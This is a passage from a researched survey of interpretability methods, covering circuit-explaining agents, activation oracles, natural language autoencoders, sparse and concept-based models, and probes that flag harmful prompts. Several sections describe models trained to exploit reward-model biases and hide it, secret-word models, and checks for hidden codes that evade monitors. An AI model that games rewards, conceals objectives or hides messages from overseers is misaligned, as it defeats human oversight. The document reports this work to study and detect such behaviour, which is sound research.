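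Agents that study language models work in a similar way. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, which starts from a circuit that researchers have already located and studies one part at a time. It looks at the part's activations or attention patterns, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal, for example by patching the part. If the test fails, HyVE records that it has ruled out that hypothesis and tries another.

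### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure an agent's errors only if they already know the right explanation. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, has agents describe functions whose inner workings they can't see. Khan and colleagues built a comparable test for circuits from 84 small transformers. Each transformer implements a known program, so the team knew what all 163 parts of the circuits did. One transformer calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP in its first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in its second layer averages the marks.

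HyVE received each circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. The team ran it with four different models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right category for a part | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the part's description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Identified the overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
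| Code ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

There were only five categories, and an agent that always chose the most common one would have scored 44%. The descriptions are a harder test. Two AI judges rated each description, and the team kept the lower rating. Even the best model scored only 0.59 on circuits with an average of two parts. Gemini identified the overall task more often than its descriptions of the parts would suggest, so a correct summary of a circuit doesn't show that the agent understood how it works.

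The stronger models usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations. They went wrong more often when testing those hypotheses, because the test was incomplete, the code failed or they never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

The team also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

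Circuits from ordinary models are more realistic, but an agent may already have read about them. Haklay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, including the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. When they simply asked Claude about that circuit, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. To see whether it was also using the experimental evidence, they mixed the real results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply only when the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Claude therefore depended on the evidence to some extent, but below 70% it may have been relying on memory, or the real pattern may still have been detectable.

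The agent did about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and explained each part in one pass. This comparison measured only agreement with the published answers, which weren't always right. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on a broader sample of text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

The largest model in either study had about 8 billion parameters. Cammarata has used AI tools to study neurons in far larger models, but there are no known correct answers to check those results against.

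### Training a model to read activations

Researchers can also give a network's activations directly to a language model and train it to describe them, rather than have an agent experiment on the network from outside. Pan and colleagues did this in 2024 with LatentQA. In their training data, a hidden instruction might tell an assistant to talk like a pirate. The explainer model receives activations from the conversation and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Because the researchers know the instruction, they know the right answer and can train the explainer to give it.

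Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider range of tasks so that they could answer almost any question. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one activation from the subject at each of them:

new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder after an early layer, and v is the activation to be explained. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect.

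The training data contained about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it received. Researchers can make unlimited examples of this kind from ordinary text. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

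The main tests used planted facts. One involved 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, though this was well above the 4% achieved by the best earlier interpretability method. It had not been trained to express uncertainty, so it often answered with little basis.

An oracle can also be right without revealing anything new. If it can recover the original text from the activations, it can answer from that text, which a person could have read. To test for this, researchers trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. An oracle had to use a model's activations to answer questions about that person, such as their favourite food. In an earlier version of this test, LatentQA explainers did not do significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues'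 oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blamed some of the errors on the LatentQA data. Many of its questions asked for details that the activations probably didn't contain, which could teach an oracle to guess or answer vaguely. The team replaced these questions with ones about what a model would write next in its chain of thought, and chose questions that were hard to answer from the text so far.

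This and other changes raised the oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Its score for specific, relevant answers rose from 0.08 to only 0.21, so vagueness remained a serious problem. Bauer and colleagues say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently, and that people can often learn just as much by reading the chain of thought.

Asking an oracle the same question several times can expose some of its guesses. In the secret-word test, one oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, this would leave 183 correct answers, compared with about 466 from single attempts. The method also can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

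### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

LatentQA needs questions with known answers, which researchers don't have for most of what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the subject. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation:

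loss = |h − reconstructor(z)|²

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small loss and teaches the reconstructor to use them better. An NLA is therefore like a sparse autoencoder that uses English text instead of a list of features. The trained NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

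The team tested NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions became more informative during training, for instance by including a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. But they also contained many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. An NLA might correctly report that a text was about Korean history but name a historical source that the text never mentioned.

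Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those claims are more often true. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text. Researchers most want claims about what the model was thinking, and nobody knows how often those are false.

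In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing reported a way to reduce the false claims in the descriptions. At the end of training, they had another language model reward verifiably true statements and penalize verifiably false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But when they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to be false.

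### How to check a fluent explanation

The main worry about all these methods is that people may believe a wrong explanation because it sounds right. An NLA's verbalizer is also about as large and as hard to understand as the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement, and that the verbalizer might add inferences of its own. A probe is much simpler and has less opportunity to add inferences.

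Researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts activations that the explainer hasn't seen. Bills and colleagues scored their neuron descriptions this way, and an NLA's reconstructor provides a similar test. However, a verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. The NLA team looked for such a code by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

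Even an honest reconstruction may be weak evidence that each claim in an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could use NLA explanations to pick out the true account of an activation. When the alternatives described other activations, the model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true account only 56–64% of the time (chance is 50%). This is a serious weakness because a safety investigator already knows which activation they are looking at and needs to know which claims about it to believe.

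Interventions are a stronger check. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model used the new rhyme about half the time.

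The team also tested a case where a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model as before. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when the team steered it in a random direction, which suggests that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

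An intervention can confirm that an activation affects a model's behavior without confirming that the explainer has described the activation correctly. For example, a natural language autoencoder may describe an activation as the model's belief that it is being tested, and such descriptions become rarer when researchers make the test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this decline doesn't show that the model has such a belief, because an activation that represented only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

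Haklay and colleagues propose a check for circuits that has a similar limit. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and see whether the model's answers change. This needs no answer key and can show that the agent has grouped the heads correctly, but it can't show whether the agent is right about what they do.

Planted facts avoid this problem because researchers know the truth in advance. In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide it. Auditing agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But a deliberately planted fact may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so success on these tests could make an explainer seem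 more reliable than it is.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a test closer to everyday behaviour. An AI predictor read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, which the researchers could check by making the edit. None of the three activation-reading tools they tried improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but it explicitly described one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases. This suggests that these tools are better at describing what a model represents than at explaining why it acts as it does.

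### Whether better models make better explainers

Optimists about automated interpretability expect each new generation of models to explain networks better than the last. If models improved at this at least as fast as networks became harder to explain, interpretability could keep pace without many more researchers.

There is some evidence that more capable models are better at explaining other models. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the three leading models wrote much better descriptions of the same circuits than the smaller Qwen model did. Explainers also improve with more data. Karvonen and colleagues compared four mixtures of training tasks, and the broadest mixture did best in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test.

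Comparisons are harder to interpret when the subject also changes. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did better than those for the two Haiku models on four of five tests, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately. But the three NLAs had different training budgets, and the team warned against treating them as a controlled comparison of model sizes. The 35% score for Claude Haiku 3.5 on the fictional biographies is also hard to compare, because its oracle was trained differently from the others.

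Some weaknesses have persisted despite more capable models or more training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions got no better. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tested in NLAs for Qwen3-8B improved early in training, but some later declined while the reconstructions kept getting better. One was revealing which technique the model had used to solve a maths problem. They suggest that the verbalizer may drop information useful to an investigator if other details help the reconstructor more.

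NLAs also become more expensive as their subjects grow, because the verbalizer is as large as the subject. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activations for a million-token conversation, the longest Kimi K3 can handle, would take 500 million tokens, or $1,000 at the price assumed earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

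Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by describing the average of many neighbouring activations. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented information, provided the invented passage filled the whole averaged stretch of text. But averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word was mostly visible at a single point. An investigator would therefore need some idea of what they were looking for before choosing how many activations to average.

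Better models also make explainers harder to test. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could reveal things that a model knew but couldn't report, such as the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the essay alone, so the same test would be little use for evaluating an NLA for Opus. Researchers will have to find new facts that each stronger model represents but can't state, and they must know those facts from another source.

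## Whether networks can be built to be easier to read

Researchers can change the model instead of improving the tools, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. Anthropic tried a mild version when it changed how neurons compute their activations, which made more neurons easy to explain. More recently, researchers at OpenAI have removed almost all of a network's connections so that people can trace the rest, and the company Guide Labs has made a model's predictions pass through a list of labelled concepts.

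### Training with almost no connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. A neuron in GPT-2 XL, for example, reads all 1,600 entries of the running sum and writes to all of them, so it has 3,200 connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across many entries, so training is more likely to represent each concept separately.

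Training adjusts every weight as usual, but after each step the software keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. The network also keeps only the largest quarter of its activations at many points.

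The models learned from Python code written by earlier OpenAI models. To study them, the team created 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text.

The team found the circuit for each task by pruning. They gave every node an on–off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to the running sum. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text. An algorithm then learned which switches to leave on by minimising:

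error on the task + c × number of nodes left on

Here c sets how strongly the algorithm favours small circuits. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means it gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its nodes.

When a sparse and a dense model were about equally good at predicting code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on that circuit's task, which shows that the rest of the network couldn't easily compensate. In GPT-2 small, other heads did compensate when researchers disabled the name-copying heads.

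### How a sparse model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and nine connections. Suppose the model has read `print('hello` and must choose the closing quotation mark. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

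A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the signal for the type of mark as its value, so it copies a negative number to the end of the text and raises the score of a single closing mark. With a double opening mark, it would copy a positive number and raise the score of a double closing mark.

The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that this task uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could therefore discover the mechanism by reading the weights, without starting from a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own explanations, far more than in dense models. But these models were also small, and the dense ones included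 Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets to close at the end of a list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 in ten tokens but only 0.02 in 100. The team therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets after a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, which suggests that they use a similar method.

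The bracket circuit is much harder to isolate. Its components, including some that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account, have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network. The team doubts that anyone could easily trace the circuit without starting from the task. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

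On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the strict test that Gao recommends as a measure of complete understanding. Replacing an unused node's activation with values from unrelated text is a harder test than freezing it at its average, because the circuit has to work despite constantly changing noise.

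### Why sparse models are so expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Most of their weights are zero, but AI chips are designed to multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply the zeros too or use its slower circuits. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on other arithmetic.

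Better software would improve efficiency, and Gao and colleagues' training method also wastes compute on neurons that stop working. But they argue that even specially designed chips couldn't process scattered weights as efficiently as solid blocks, because each weight would need its own route from memory. They conclude that developers can't feasibly build readable frontier models this way.

Their results on growth are more encouraging. Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to read. The wider network has more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a network of fixed size made it easier to read but less capable.

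So far, though, the team has struggled to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. The team also accepts that large models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparsity would produce a huge circuit that people still couldn't understand.

### Bridges to ordinary models

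A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to achieve this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge translates in both directions:

sparse activations ≈ encoder(dense activations)

dense activations ≈ decoder(sparse activations)

Two models could represent the same things but use them differently, so accurate translation between them isn't enough. The team also ran hybrids of the two models. A run might start in the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse model, or go the other way. The team trained the sparse model and bridges to make the hybrids' predictions match those of the original dense model. If this worked perfectly, a researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model and expect the dense model to carry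 out the same steps in the same layers.

The team tested the idea on a four-layer dense model. They gave it text that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark.

They also tried to make the dense model treat a line containing `return True`, which should end with a new line, as if it contained `while True`, which needs a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

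These tests show that certain signals in the sparse model correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes those signals the same way. The hybrid runs also switched between models only once, whereas two 48-layer models could be combined layer by layer in about 280 trillion ways.

Using bridges still requires training a sparse model, and Gao and colleagues think that doing this for everything a frontier model does would take a prohibitive amount of computation. They suggest training a bridged model only on text related to an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Researchers would then have to know in advance which text to include.

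### Making predictions pass through concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a much cheaper approach. They kept an ordinary transformer and added a "concept module" between its last layer and the final scores. The module replaces the running sum with three parts:

running sum = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or "formal tone", come from a list of more than 33,000 that the team built by having language models label millions of documents. There are three times as many unknown concepts, which have no labels. The model learns these during training to represent whatever the known ones miss. Each concept has its own direction and a strength between 0 and 1.

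Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of these contributions. If the score for "goal" were 10, it might consist of 5 from "football", 3 from unknown concepts and 2 from the remainder. Removing the football contribution at this last step would lower the score by 5. A sparse autoencoder can offer a similar breakdown, but only after training and with an error that may hide something important.

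To make the model use the labelled concepts, the team annotated its training text and penalised it for failing to detect concepts that were present. They also randomly removed the remainder during training so that the model would rely on it less.

The module doesn't explain how the transformer decided that "football" was relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they guarantee answers to particular questions about a prediction, but they don't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. A plan to deceive a user could form in the ordinary layers, and the module would reveal it only if the plan activated a suitable concept. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In one of their examples, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender.

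### How they measured readability

The team used four measures:

- how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts in new text
- how much the known and unknown concepts overlap
- how much of each prediction comes from concepts rather than the remainder
- how well the tokens that a known concept favours match its label, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5

All four improved as the team used more compute. In Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, concepts accounted for about 88% of each prediction, and the average rating for the labels was 3.77 after the main stages of training.

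The 88% includes unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read. Training also directly rewarded good results on the first two measures and discouraged use of the remainder, so some improvement was to be expected. The label ratings are more informative because the original training objective didn't directly reward them. More training didn't always help, because the overlap between known and unknown concepts increased sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, and further training only partly reversed this.

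Another test is whether people can use the concepts to control the model. After the main training run, strengthening a concept made it more prominent in the text than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing became much worse. Some rarer concepts never activated, however much the team strengthened them. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to such changes, which made the concepts more prominent and improved the writing.

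### Whether the performance cost grows

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module at four levels of compute, which spanned about three orders of magnitude. At each level they trained four to six sizes of each type. They included both models that write from left to right and diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens within a block of text. For each type, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level:

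loss = a × compute^b

A more negative b means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. Adding the module changed b from −0.060 to −0.070 in the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, these changes would lower the loss of the readable models relative to the ordinary ones by about 7% and 12%, respectively.

Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset, but these results suggest that it shrinks with scale. The main reason is probably that the list of concepts stays the same length as models grow. Small models are at a severe disadvantage because the module makes up about 89% of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, compared with only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

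The curves show how the gap changes, not how large it is at each size, and extending them is risky. In a more detailed fit, the lowest loss achievable with unlimited compute was 1.19 for left-to-right models with the module and 1.86 for those without. Taken literally, this means readable models would eventually become much better than ordinary ones. More likely, the small models' disadvantage distorted the fit, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

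The team compared Steerling-8B's benchmark scores with those of other developers' models. The columns use different sets of tests, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Model | Average before instruction training | Average after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
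| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and about 26% below afterwards. Madsen and colleagues say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the module may not be responsible for the whole gap. The team also made mistakes that had little to do with readability, such as hiding too many tokens late in training and including too little maths and code. A fairer test would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the module.

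The overhead could also grow if larger models needed longer lists of concepts. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. A module with that many known concepts, in a model as wide as Kimi K3, would need about 172 billion parameters, or 6% of Kimi K3's total. Developers might accept that, but they would also have to label their training data with millions of concepts.

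### Whether developers would use them

The obvious objection to readable designs is that a developer that released a slower or weaker model would lose customers to competitors. This objection seems decisive against weight-sparse models. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and every answer would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

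Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable models as references, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They don't expect developers to sell these models. If sparse and dense networks learn similar circuits, researchers could study a mechanism in a readable model and then look for it in a frontier model. There is some evidence that the circuits are similar, since the bracket trick worked on both kinds of model and both predict many of the same tokens poorly.

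A reference model can't contain mechanisms for things it can't do, as the smaller Chinchilla model showed on multiple-choice questions. A readable model as capable as GPT-3 might show how models handle grammar or recall facts, but probably not how a frontier model plans hours of work or hides its intentions.

Developers are more likely to adopt readable designs that add little overhead. They already use grouped-query attention, which may also make circuits more compact. The concept module is another candidate, since it would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters if the list of concepts stayed at its present length. But it adds little overhead largely because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so developers would still need other tools to find out why the model activated a particular concept.

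## What interpretability has contributed to the study of frontier models

Developers can test a model on thousands of prompts, read its chain of thought or have another model review its work. These methods take less effort than looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues built their survey around the question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The answer depends partly on whether interpretability finds anything that the other methods miss.

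### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help to detect prompts from users who intend harm. They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the running sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the entries, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A sparse probe has the same form, but its inputs are the strengths of a few features from an SAE's dictionary.

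The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, including some harmful requests with text meant to trick the model into complying and some harmless ones with alarming text, such as a prompt that asked only how many words a dangerous request had. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected the sparse probes to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

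The linear probe detected harmful prompts better than the probes built on SAE features. The team measured the chance that a probe would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

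The SAE had also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The probe would therefore rank about 5% of unfamiliar pairs wrongly, up from about 0.1%.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary lacked some of the right features or harmful intent isn't a combination of a few features. Either way, the simpler tool would be better for catching harmful requests.

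Other teams had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes in four difficult conditions: little training data, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called these results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier, and warned that an SAE with a lower reconstruction error may be no more useful for such tasks.

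SAEs have had some successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions one study that used them to remove bias from a classifier and another that used them to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. But each study covered a single example, and they varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with simpler methods.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can detect a chosen concept or steer a model to write about it. The steering results were also disappointing, because no method that changed the model's activations worked as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. For detection, simply subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it was hard to beat. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

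### Probes in deployed systems

These results favored probes over dictionaries. Probes also need very little computation. Gemma 2 9B does roughly 9 billion multiplications for each token, and a linear probe on its running sum adds 3,584, less than one-millionth as many. A second language model that reads the same text could easily need as much computation as the first.

Google has added probes for detecting misuse to public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, a 2026 paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues. They found that existing probes often failed on inputs much longer than those in their training data, and designed new ones to handle long inputs. They also recommend combining probes with a language model that checks the text.

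Probes are combined with slower, more accurate checks because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Those flags would be useless as a basis for banning users, but the slower check would have to run on only about 1% of the traffic.

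A deployed probe therefore mostly saves money, since a language model that read every prompt could do much the same job without access to activations. The probe doesn't show how Gemini represents harm. Outsiders can't examine Google's probes directly, but they can train similar ones on open models.

### Looking for something nobody has named

Supporters of dictionaries reply that these comparisons use the wrong task, because a dictionary, unlike a probe, might show researchers something they hadn't thought to look for.

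When Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, one of the best seemed to detect question marks. They realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions, without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score even though the probe outperformed it.

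Kantamneni and colleagues also used an SAE to find problems in their data. In a dataset about grammar, one feature identified grammatical sentences about as accurately as the official labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But they got similar results without an SAE. For example, they ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and read the passages with the highest scores, which showed what the probe had really learned.

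In these cases the SAE revealed more about the data than about the model. A careful reader could have noticed the missing questions from a few dozen prompts. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs could be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour in a model, where researchers often don't know what to label. A fair way to test this would be to hide something in a model and ask people to find it.

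### Searching for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to believe that reward models, which score its answers during training, had exploitable biases. The supposed biases included favouring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

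Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective:

| Teams | What they could use | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Prompts and answers only | No |

The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and behavioural experiments. All three teams with access to the model's internals also had its training data, so the result shows that access helped but not how much interpretability contributed. A fifth team with the training data but not the weights would have made the comparison much more informative.

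One team's failure also doesn't prove that behavioural testing couldn't have worked. Someone who happened to ask for many recipes might have become suspicious about the chocolate, but would still have had to connect it with bottled water and guess the common cause while the model tried to hide it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes the Jacobian lens, a method that aims to find words a model could say but hasn't said. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of numbers that describes how a small change in each input of a calculation affects each output.

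Suppose a researcher slightly changes the running sum at some middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final running sum, both at that token and at later ones. The team measured these effects for 1,000 prompts and averaged them to produce one table, J, for each layer. To read a list of activations h, they calculate:

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final running sum into token scores, and norm is a rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and works well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers.

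The averaging separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. In this invented example, a researcher makes the same small change in three prompts and records how much the scores of two words rise:

| Word | A question about legs | A story | A poem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| eight | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first prompt, the change mainly makes the model say "eight". The average shows that "spider" is a better name for it.

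Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

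The team calls the part of the activations that such words can describe the J-space. It contains up to about 25 words at a time and accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. For questions that require an unstated step, it matters much more than its size suggests. When the team swapped only the J-space part of a concept, the answer changed as expected in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the rest of the concept instead changed the answer as expected in 28% of cases, or 6% when the team kept the J-space from changing in response.

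Much of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The paper compares this with the way people can describe some of their thoughts but not the processes that control their posture.

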